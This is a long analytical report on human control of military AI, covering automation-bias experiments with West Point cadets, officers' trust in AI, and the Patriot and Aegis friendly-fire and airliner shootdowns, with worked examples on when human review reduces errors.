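The claim comes from one man, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Without a link, the drones could not have reported what they hit, so someone must have established the deaths another way. Small Wars Journal says that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which is hard to reconcile with its open use of terminal guidance. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* more plausibly describes the rule as a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, and reports that officials were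 discussing with companies whether to loosen the ban.

### Why a strike seldom reveals who chose the target

Suppose a video shows a drone hitting a lorry 20 seconds after jamming cut its link to the pilot. The video would look the same whether the pilot marked the lorry just before the link failed or the software picked it afterwards. Other kinds of evidence help more, but each leaves some uncertainty.

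| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the strike | What the drone hit | Whether a person had chosen it |
| Radio signals | Whether the drone had a link | Whether an operator used the link, or had chosen the target before it failed |
| A processor in the wreckage | What kind of software the drone could run | Which software it ran, and in which mode |
| The drone's software and settings | Whether it could select targets on that flight | How often the army uses that mode |
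| The operator's records | Who approved the attack, and when | How carefully that person looked |

The last two kinds of evidence are the most useful and the hardest to get. Small Wars Journal points out that drones without a link to an operator may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful attacks harder to prove and easier to deny. Decision-support software leaves even less evidence, because the damage from a missile doesn't show whether an officer spent ten seconds or ten minutes checking the software's advice.

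Finding an AI processor in a drone's wreckage is only weak evidence that the drone selected its own targets. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 drones of a certain type select their own targets, and that 18 of those carry an AI processor. The other 80 need a person to choose the target, but 48 of them carry the same processor for navigation or terminal guidance. Of the 66 drones with the processor, 18 select their own targets. Finding the processor therefore raises the chance that a drone selected its own targets from 20 to about 27 per cent, and an official who treated it as proof of full autonomy would be wrong almost three times out of four.

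### "They won't care"

The British official's remark combines two independent claims. A government can ignore the law and still want people to control its weapons, because it fears disloyal officers, wasted missiles or attacks on its own troops. It can also keep a person in the loop and order that person to fire at ambulances. NATO therefore cannot infer from Russia's conduct towards civilians how much Russia will automate.

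NATO also cannot count on its rivals to keep requiring human approval. A software update could remove the approval step from thousands of drones overnight, and Chinese articles about human responsibility would not prevent it. But the case for automatic air defence does not depend on a rival's policy, because an air base has the same few seconds to stop an incoming drone whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

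An official who argues that NATO should drop human approval for its own strikes because of what rivals do should be able to show that a rival has dropped it for the same kind of strike and gained an advantage as a result. No public evidence yet establishes either point for China or Russia, and the Ukrainian company that says it tried strikes without approval in 2024 has not done so again.

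## How do officers respond to advice from AI?

Researchers have used three main methods to study whether reviewers can tell good advice from bad: asking officers what they would trust, testing people once on an artificial task, and watching staff use the software in exercises. Evidence from exercises is much harder to find than the other two kinds. The type of evidence behind a claim matters because an officer may sincerely say in a survey that AI needs close supervision and still accept whatever the software recommends at the end of a night shift.

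### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course at the US Military Academy at West Point to take an online survey. The 236 who completed it received bonus credit worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points.

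The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's, using the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave them the right answer afterwards. Ten test rounds followed, in which they had either ten or seven seconds and could not see the whole aircraft. A typical test round had three steps:

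1. The cadet identified the aircraft as friendly or enemy.
2. The cadet received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still in testing.
3. The cadet kept the first answer or changed it.

The researchers randomly varied the adviser, the description and whether the advice was correct. In about one in nine rounds, the cadet got no advice and could not change the answer.

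Two of the researchers, Horowitz and Kahn, had designed the experiment for an earlier study. In 2022 they ran it with about 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. To get a group comparable with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected the 702 people in that sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
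|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice from AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| Changed their answer after advice from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was "extensively" tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
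| The same, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public did. The overall rates were 6.5 per cent for cadets and 11.6 per cent for the public in the paper's main comparison, but 14 and 23 per cent in its summary tables. The paper doesn't explain why the two sets of figures differ.

The public's switching rates hardly varied with who gave the advice or how well tested the adviser was said to be. Cadets also treated the algorithm and the human analyst about the same, but they switched nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. The description had nothing to do with accuracy in this experiment, so the cadets were responding to a label, though it would be sensible to give more weight to a real adviser that had been well tested. A headquarters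 could probably make its staff more likely to follow its software's advice by calling the software "extensively tested", even if the tests took place in another climate or against another enemy's vehicles.

### When the advice was wrong

The main result comes from the easier test rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 such rounds, and the public did so in 143 of 1,592. These totals include rounds in which the AI was right, where this mistake was impossible. Kahn and colleagues therefore also analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent of the time (15.0 to 21.3). The cadets'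 odds of following wrong advice were about 60 per cent lower than the public's.

The difference is large, and the intervals do not overlap, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But it is based on only 20 mistakes by cadets.

The same paper reports that cadets showed as much algorithm aversion as the public, at 44.4 and 45.1 per cent. Those figures are much less informative than they look, because the researchers counted aversion whenever a participant received correct advice from the AI and did not switch to it. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly had no reason to switch, but apparently still counted as averse. The cadets played 516 rounds, so 44.4 per cent is 229 cases of aversion. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, or roughly 258, which means cadets were counted as averse in 89 per cent of those. Cadets who got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right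 cannot plausibly have needed correcting that often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice is therefore weak.

### Why the cadets may have done better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching about AI, helped the cadets, but they say they cannot prove this. Nobody assigned students at random to West Point or to a civilian university, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they started. A better test would be to give half of a class the AI training first and compare the two halves before the other half takes it.

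One finding suggests that AI education was not the main thing protecting cadets from wrong advice. Cadets knew much more about AI than the public did: 14 per cent of them answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly, compared with 0.3 per cent of the original 9,000 adults. But in the model of rounds where the advice was wrong, a person's AI background did not predict mistakes.

Skill at the task is another possible explanation. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time, and the public got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice from anyone. A gap between the groups remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill, so skill may still explain part of that gap.

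The cadets were also mostly men and trained in one country's army, while the public sample came from nine countries and had more women than men. The public answered in 2022, largely or entirely before ChatGPT made AI advice familiar, and the cadets answered three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft's shape takes no knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice could have changed in those three years.

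Even if the cadets' advantage is real, the task was very different from work in a targeting cell. Nobody would die if a cadet misidentified an aircraft. The cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet served as officers. They committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas an analyst using software like Maven usually sees an object that the software has already labelled. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, such as relying on the software to flag outdated intelligence, as some staff reportedly did before the Minab strike.

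The advice was also unusually bad. It was right about half the time, no better than a coin toss, so the best policy was to ignore it, and cadets came closer to doing so than the public did. The same resistance would be a mistake with a tool that was right 95 per cent of the time, because a person who is right 77 per cent of the time without help would do better to accept everything it proposed.

Software fit for military service should be much more accurate than a coin toss, and that accuracy may make its users less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen a system get 300 targets right may not look hard at the next one. The experiment could not reproduce that habit because it had only ten rounds and gave poor advice.

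### A little knowledge of AI

The original nine-country study's finding about AI education was less reassuring. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's AI background using knowledge questions, familiarity with the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. They compared this score with how often people changed their answers after advice from an algorithm.

People with the least background in AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for those with somewhat more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. With familiarity, meaning how much people had heard or read about AI, the rate rose more sharply, from 19 to 29 per cent, before falling to 22. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. On their reading, people who know nothing about AI tend to dismiss it, those who know a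 little rely on it too much, and those who know a lot are more selective.

About half the advice was correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and these curves show reliance more directly than bias. Another result supports the idea that experts were more selective. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with more AI background made better use of the algorithm's advice, and their accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent.

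The worry for an army is that a one-day course might move staff from healthy ignorance to the top of the curve. The data cannot confirm this, because Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, and a civilian who follows AI news may differ in many ways from a sergeant sent on a course. The right-hand end of the curve is also the least certain, because few people had high scores.

Confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with about 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score. The perfect scorers followed a well-tested algorithm about 20 per cent of the time and one still in testing 16 per cent of the time, while people who had done badly did not distinguish between the two. This suggests that people who cannot do a task themselves will struggle to judge software that does it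 for them, which could become a problem if analysts stop practising.

### What officers say they would trust

The West Point survey also shows why attitudes are a poor guide to behaviour. It combined responses to seven statements about AI into a trust score from 0 to 1. Cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, so a headquarters that measured only trust would have expected the two groups to behave alike. But their responses to individual statements differed. The public agreed by a margin of 26.6 percentage points that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while cadets disagreed by a margin of 6.9 points. Cadets were also more excited about AI and more inclined to call it dangerous.

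Senior officers' opinions of AI vary with how an army would use it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, asked them to imagine a large war in which the US Army uses a new AI technology against an equally strong enemy. He randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, its purpose and the number of civilians it would kill. Each officer saw nine versions and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale. This method, called a conjoint experiment, estimates how much each feature contributes to an overall judgment.

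Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that mixed human and machine control. Those figures are about 3.4 and 3.7 on the original scale, so officers preferred some human control but did not, on average, distrust full autonomy. They also trusted manually operated systems less than mixed ones. Trust in fully autonomous systems fell further when the systems would carry out strikes. One officer wrote, "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision."

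Expected civilian deaths affected trust far more than autonomy did. Trust averaged 0.47 when the expected number of deaths was highest, 0.31 lower than when it was lowest. High precision, a large contribution to the mission, and either American or international regulation raised trust. Whether the system worked on the ground, in the air or in space made no difference.

Reading that China or Russia had adopted the technology also did not increase officers' trust in it. This is only limited evidence against the argument that rivals will force NATO to automate. A rival's adoption of a system is no evidence that it works, and an officer could consider the system unreliable but still want it for fear of falling behind. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, called it a serious problem that officers can approve the use of such technologies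 without trusting them.

The experiment shows which features change officers' answers. Earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers could not do this because they were mostly descriptive, according to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*. But the officers in the experiment never received advice from AI. They rated a description of a weapon or sensor, without time pressure or sleep deprivation, and some of the random combinations of features were unrealistic. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario was about a technology in the field, and an officer could answer very differently about software that recommends whether to go to war.

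Surveys of other groups had similar results. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow studied American cadets in *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). Kahn and colleagues summarise this research as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armies should use and oversee it. According to Lushenko, a 2025 study of senior British officers by Miron and others found that largely similar considerations shaped their attitudes.

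*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports surveys from 2023 and 2025 of students on the General Staff Officer Course in Finland, which joined NATO in 2023. The students strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed "on the loop". Taken literally, that term requires less human control than approving each action, but many officers may have understood it more loosely.

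### Exercises and simulations

There is much less evidence about what officers do with AI advice at work. At a defence conference in Estonia, Peter Bovet Emanuel, a lecturer at the Swedish Defence University, said an AI planning tool had been more efficient than its human users in a joint Swedish-Norwegian exercise. TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield* (2026) reports his remark but not how many officers took part, what they planned or how efficiency was measured.

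The result is plausible, because software can compare routes and supply loads faster than a staff officer. But a tool that writes a plan in ten minutes is more efficient than staff who need six hours, even if its plan is slightly worse. Emanuel said that the comparison should cover speed, precision, reliability and the mental load on staff, and that developers should define these measures before building the system. Lieutenant Colonel Herwin Meerveld, a Dutch officer on the same panel, pointed out that armed forces would first have to agree on what a good decision is, which is difficult even without AI.

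To learn about human control, the organisers would also have needed to record how many of the tool's mistakes the officers caught. The American Scarlet Dragon exercises have a similar limitation, since their best-known result is about staff numbers.

The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield* describes realistic simulations in which participants had to decide whether to use lethal force. Researchers recorded their choices instead of asking for opinions. The results suggest that people may sometimes give no weight to an AI tool's data, although most researchers assume that people will at least consider it. If that also happens in a headquarters, an army could buy accurate software and make no better decisions. Australia is a NATO partner rather than a member, and a simulation cannot recreate the fear of killing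 someone by mistake, but it is a better guide to behaviour than a questionnaire.

### Are officers adapting?

None of the studies described here can show that officers are adapting to AI. That would require testing the same people before and after months of using it, and comparing them with a similar group that had not used it, because officers also gain experience and change jobs in the meantime. Lushenko notes that his data come from a single point in time and don't show how trust might change as AI matures. The Finnish surveys took place two years apart but covered different classes of students, so a difference between them would not show that any officer had changed.

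Experience with AI could lower or raise people's trust in it. Lushenko cites research in which users began with high trust and lost some of it after they saw a system underperform. Officers who use a reliable system might become more trusting, as Lyell and Coiera's review would suggest. The West Point cadets would be a useful group to follow, because they all become Army officers after graduation. Researchers could repeat the aircraft test after two years of service and compare the lieutenants who had used targeting software with those who had not.

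### When review makes decisions worse

The suspicious officer in the earlier example rejected targets at random, but even a reviewer who can spot errors will introduce some, and may add more than they remove. Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are wrong. A careful reviewer catches half of the errors, which leaves 50, but also overturns 2 per cent of the 900 correct proposals, which adds 18. Review still helps in this case, because 68 decisions are wrong, or 6.8 per cent, compared with 10 per cent without it.

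A less accurate reviewer also catches half of the errors but overturns 10 per cent of the correct proposals. That adds 90 mistakes to the 50 the reviewer missed, so 14 per cent of decisions are wrong, compared with the 10 per cent the headquarters would have got wrong with no review.

In general, let *e* be the share of advice that is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *o* the share of correct advice that the reviewer overturns. The share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*. Review reduces errors only if *o* is less than *ec*/(1 − *e*). In the example, this means that the reviewer overturns less than 5.6 per cent of correct advice.

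This limit gets stricter as the software improves, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct proposals to spoil. The table assumes that both reviewers always catch half of the errors.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Wrong decisions without review | With the careful reviewer | With the clumsier reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 21.2% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 6.8% | 14% |
| 2% | 2% | 3.0% | 10.8% |

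The first row roughly matches the accuracy reported for Maven in 2024. With software that inaccurate, even the clumsier reviewer removes many more errors than they add. The careful reviewer clearly helps at 10 per cent but makes the result slightly worse in the last row. Real reviewers may do even worse there, because people who hardly ever see an error probably become less likely to notice one.

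The table treats all mistakes as equal, but in an attack they seldom are, so it doesn't show that NATO should drop human review once its software is good enough. At a 10 per cent error rate, the clumsier reviewer prevents 50 wrongful strikes and cancels 90 justified ones, so the review is still worthwhile if striking a wrong target is at least twice as bad as missing a right one. If the software is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the same reviewer prevents 10 wrongful strikes and cancels 98 justified ones, and a wrongful strike would have to be almost ten times as bad for the review to be worthwhile. Many people would accept that ratio if the wrong target might be a school and the right one an empty supply depot.

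Unless the object could be an airliner, an air defence operator may do more harm by rejecting a correct warning than by accepting a false one, because a missile may then reach a crowded base.

The West Point results can't be used to fill in this formula, because their published categories apparently don't distinguish a cadet who caught the AI's error from one who had already made the same error, or a cadet who overruled correct advice from one who agreed with it. A headquarters could measure both rates in an exercise. It would mix known errors into a list of proposals, record each reviewer's own assessment before showing the software's, and compare the final decisions with the correct answers.

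## What happened when crews supervised automatic air defences?

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. American crews have used Patriot and Aegis since the 1980s, and in their three best-known accidents they shot down an airliner and two friendly jets, killing 293 people. These cases show how people behaved when a wrong decision could kill, which the experiments with AI advice could not show. They don't show how often supervision succeeds, because nobody investigates when a crew correctly refuses to fire.

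### The modes of Patriot and Aegis

Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. They also use identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that prompts an aircraft's transponder to reply with a code. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile or have a broken transponder. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the two systems' modes correspond. On Aegis, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that the crew switches on.

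| What the system does | Patriot | Aegis | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects | Manual identification | Manual identification | Identifies each object from its position, speed, IFF reply and emissions |
| Also identifies them | Automatic identification mode | Identification doctrine | Checks the labels and decides whether to fire |
| Also picks out threats | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Auto SM doctrine | Approves each shot |
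| Also fires | Automatic engagement mode | Auto-Special doctrine | Watches and can halt the engagement |

The human is on the loop only in the last row, though in the row above it the operator may be approving a label that the software chose.

Hawley (2017) worked with Patriot as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years, much of that time for the US Army. In *Patriot Wars*, he recounts that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly jets and airliners, where mistaken identity is much more likely. Its automatic mode also gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement.

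When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use its automatic engagement mode. Crews used it in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each. According to Hawley, apparent success made the Army complacent. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

The Army also had reason to fear missing a real missile. In 1991, Patriot failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers (Ding 2024, *Machine Failing*).

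### Two friendly jets in 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the inquiry summary in the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

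The inquiry found several causes, many of which predated that minute:

- Engineers had based the software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles on weapons from all over the world instead of those Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that gave no warning in the cockpit.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.
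- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic around them.
- Training had taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the software's first classification had been correct.

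The inquiry describes a crew that decided to fire, which suggests that a human was in the loop. This fits Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita's finding that in some of the 2003 incidents an operator confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track.

The second shootdown, of a US Navy F/A-18, happened in automatic mode. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders had ordered launchers kept on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile on the radar, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile with its own seeker and homed in on the F/A-18, killing the pilot.

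The standby order was a sensible safeguard, but it turned a routine command into permission to fire. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged unfairly, with hindsight, because the director and crews had acted as the Army had trained them to. He doesn't give the number of seconds available.

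Both crews were also operating in a war with far more aircraft flights than missile attacks. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a count by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. If software detected all nine missiles but mistook one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would raise about eight false alarms. Almost half of its warnings would then be wrong, even though it classified 99.98 per cent of the sorties correctly. The error rate is invented and not every sortie passed a Patriot battery, but the example shows why a crew that trusts a very accurate system can still shoot down friendly aircraft.

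### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew told Captain Will Rogers that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards the ship. He fired two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

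The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's testimony with the ship's data tapes. The tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor. The crew misunderstood what it was doing because of two errors.

The first concerned IFF. An operator picked up a single reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was transmitting only in Mode III. The operator had aimed the query at the airport, and it did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

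In the second error, a petty officer repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as the explanation, in which a person who expects an attack rejects data that doesn't fit. Rogers's main air defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. He told investigators, "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people."

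Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first radar detection and the decision to fire. Rogers heard of the threat about four minutes before he fired, but he was concentrating on the gunboats. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, judged that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. The large screens Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings and was low enough to attack. If Crowe was right, a crew who read the altitude correctly might still have fired.

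### Did Aegis identify the airliner as civilian?

Some later accounts present the Vincennes as a case of people overruling a machine that was right. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, citing a 2018 magazine article, write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in their West Point study as an example of the harm algorithm aversion can do.

The inquiry supports the part about climbing but contradicts the part about identification. Crowe wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft" it tracked and that identification remained a human judgment. The crew changed the track's first label, "unidentified assumed hostile", to F-14. American guidance in the Gulf at the time was to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy, and Crist ordered a correction.

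The Mode III signal suggested that the aircraft might be civilian, but Iranian military aircraft used that mode too, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. A sailor checked the airline schedule but overlooked the flight, partly because the room was dark, the flight was late, and the two airports were in different time zones.

"Algorithm aversion" is therefore a poor description of this accident. The crew acted against correct altitude data but accepted a misleading IFF reading from the same ship's equipment. The adviser didn't check the data because he trusted his shipmates, not because he had decided that Aegis was unreliable. A human was also in the loop, since Rogers had to turn a key to fire.

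### The Army's habits and the Navy's

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the two systems to show how organisations shape automation bias. The equipment works in similar ways, but the Army favoured the machine's decisions and the Navy favoured people's. They note that the Army's default was automatic fire, and that critics said its training relied on "rote drills" instead of judgment. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction and makes the people on watch responsible.

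The contrast is useful but not clear-cut. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the shootdown, so it doesn't show how the Vincennes crew had learned to think. It also tells sailors to assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and they can't get the correct IFF reply. The Patriot crew treated the silent Tornado in much the same way. The two services may have differed more about who should decide than about what to do when in doubt.

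Giving people the decision also doesn't ensure that they check one another. Rogers used "command by negation", under which subordinates go ahead unless the commander objects. He had moved his best air defence officer to a seat beside him as an adviser and left that officer's usual post to someone less experienced. Crist concluded that this removed a second check on incoming reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the crew had trained with Aegis for a year, including in simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of a real battle.

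Three accidents in two wars can't establish which service's approach is safer. A fair comparison would need the hours each system spent on watch, the wrong shots crews prevented, and the real threats they missed.

### What changed afterwards

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that after the Vincennes inquiry, the Pentagon promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators but disciplined nobody. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The British inquiry led to recommendations that crews test their IFF after take-off and that the Tornado's cockpit warn them of every kind of IFF failure.

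The response to the F/A-18 shootdown was more drastic, with the Air Force barring Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that such permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

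The Army also accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question its classifications. But it did not substantially lengthen training, and soldiers still changed jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of upgraded software, crews made similar mistakes when events did not go as expected.

Some analysts put more of the blame on how armed forces buy and design these systems. Ding traces both the Vincennes and the Patriot accidents partly to flaws in software development. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for oversight are "largely fixed" once a system is in use, and calls for certification before the military awards a contract. The missing altitude display and Patriot's all-or-nothing automatic mode support this argument. But after Patriot entered service, the armed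 forces could still have narrowed its missile criteria, loaded the missing codes and trained crews differently.

### Boredom, fading skills and a short veto

After the 2003 shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how crews could be vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that they can do this reliably. Automation leaves operators with less to do but more indicators to watch, and long periods without errors encourage them to stop checking. When something goes wrong, they take longer to notice and to work out what is happening.

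Crews' skills also fade because the machine does the routine work that would have given them practice. Simulators help, but they rarely prepare crews for the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most. In Hawley's view, an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. American policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he saw officials accept little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" as meeting that requirement.

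A minute may also be too short for an operator to check an alarm with headquarters. Suppose the operator needs 15 seconds to understand the alarm, 20 to reach headquarters and 20 to get an answer. That leaves five seconds to stop the shot. If the message has to pass through a neighbouring battery, as it did for the crew that fired on the Tornado, and this adds ten seconds, the answer arrives too late.

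Hawley still supports automatic fire against large missile salvos, where he thinks trusting the system too little is also a mistake. He wants crews to practise on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system and when to check it.

### From fixed rules to systems that learn

The software in these accidents followed rules that engineers had written, so British investigators could identify the criteria that were too broad and recommend narrower ones. Software that learns from examples may have no such rule to correct. Its mistakes depend partly on its training data and can change after an update, so a crew's experience with one version may not apply to the next. The Patriot record is therefore weak evidence of whether a learning system would misidentify aircraft more or less often than the older software did.

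The findings about people should carry over better, because they are about watching a machine that is usually right. They apply most directly to crews defending a base or a ship, and less to an analyst who has an hour to review a list of targets. Better software may leave crews with less practice at catching its mistakes. If false alarms fall from one a week to one a year, a soldier who spends a year with a battery may face only one, and have no earlier one to learn from.

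## How could human control survive at higher speed?

Crews may have only seconds to use a veto, so most proposed remedies give people more time, either by having them make decisions before the attack or by sending them fewer cases. Others try to help people make better use of the time they have.

| Remedy | What changes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | A commander decides beforehand what the system may attack | Targets outside the limits get away | Decades of use in air defence, including accidents when the limits were too broad |
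| Risk tiers | Attacks in which a mistake would do more harm need more approval | Slower attacks on vehicles and people | Some national rules already draw such lines, but their effect is unmeasured |
| Review by exception | Only doubtful cases reach a person | Nobody sees the software's confident mistakes | Varies by system; some confidence scores have been badly wrong |
| Interface and routine | Reviewers get better information and a manageable workload | Fewer targets per hour | Experiments on related tasks, little from operations |
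| Training and audit | Crews practise on hard cases, and others check their decisions | Staff time | Accident reports and expert opinion |

### Deciding before the attack

A commander can limit the type of target, the area, the period and the number of engagements, and let the system act by itself within those limits. This can replace a few seconds of supervision with hours of preparation, in which staff study civilian traffic and lawyers examine the plan. Devitt describes setting such limits as a form of command, in which people stay responsible for how they deploy a system without constantly controlling it.

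Narrow limits on area and time reduce what the system can encounter, as with the earlier loitering munition. The list of target types restricts what it attacks only if it recognises objects correctly. If it doesn't, the cap on engagements limits the damage. For example, if the software mistakes birds for drones, a cap of 30 stops it after 30 engagements.

Stock exchanges use a similar device. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced automatic pauses in trading in individual shares. But an exchange can halt all traders at once, and NATO has no way to pause an adversary's weapons along with its own.

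The main objection is that a commander cannot judge in advance what nobody foresaw. In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) point out that even a simple mechanical device, the chaotic pendulum, soon becomes impossible to predict in practice. They argue that as the delay between order and action grows and the situation becomes more complex, most people would stop calling the control effective or meaningful. Confining the system to a known area helps, but they doubt that this would satisfy a law requiring meaningful control.

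Shorter orders reduce the problem. Suppose an unforeseen event important enough to change the order happens at random, once every 50 hours on average. The chance of one occurring during a 20-minute order is about 0.7 per cent, compared with 21 per cent during a 12-hour order. Renewing a 20-minute order all day doesn't reduce the number of such events, but none can go unexamined for more than 20 minutes as long as someone looks at new information before each renewal.

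The system itself might also recognise some unexpected events. TNO's *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (2023), a position paper from a Dutch research institute, says an AI system needs objectives consistent with those of the whole human-machine team, and a model of the world for reasoning about the effects of its actions. Such a system could hold fire when a bus appears, provided its model includes buses and its sensors can detect them.

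### Sorting cases by the harm a mistake would do

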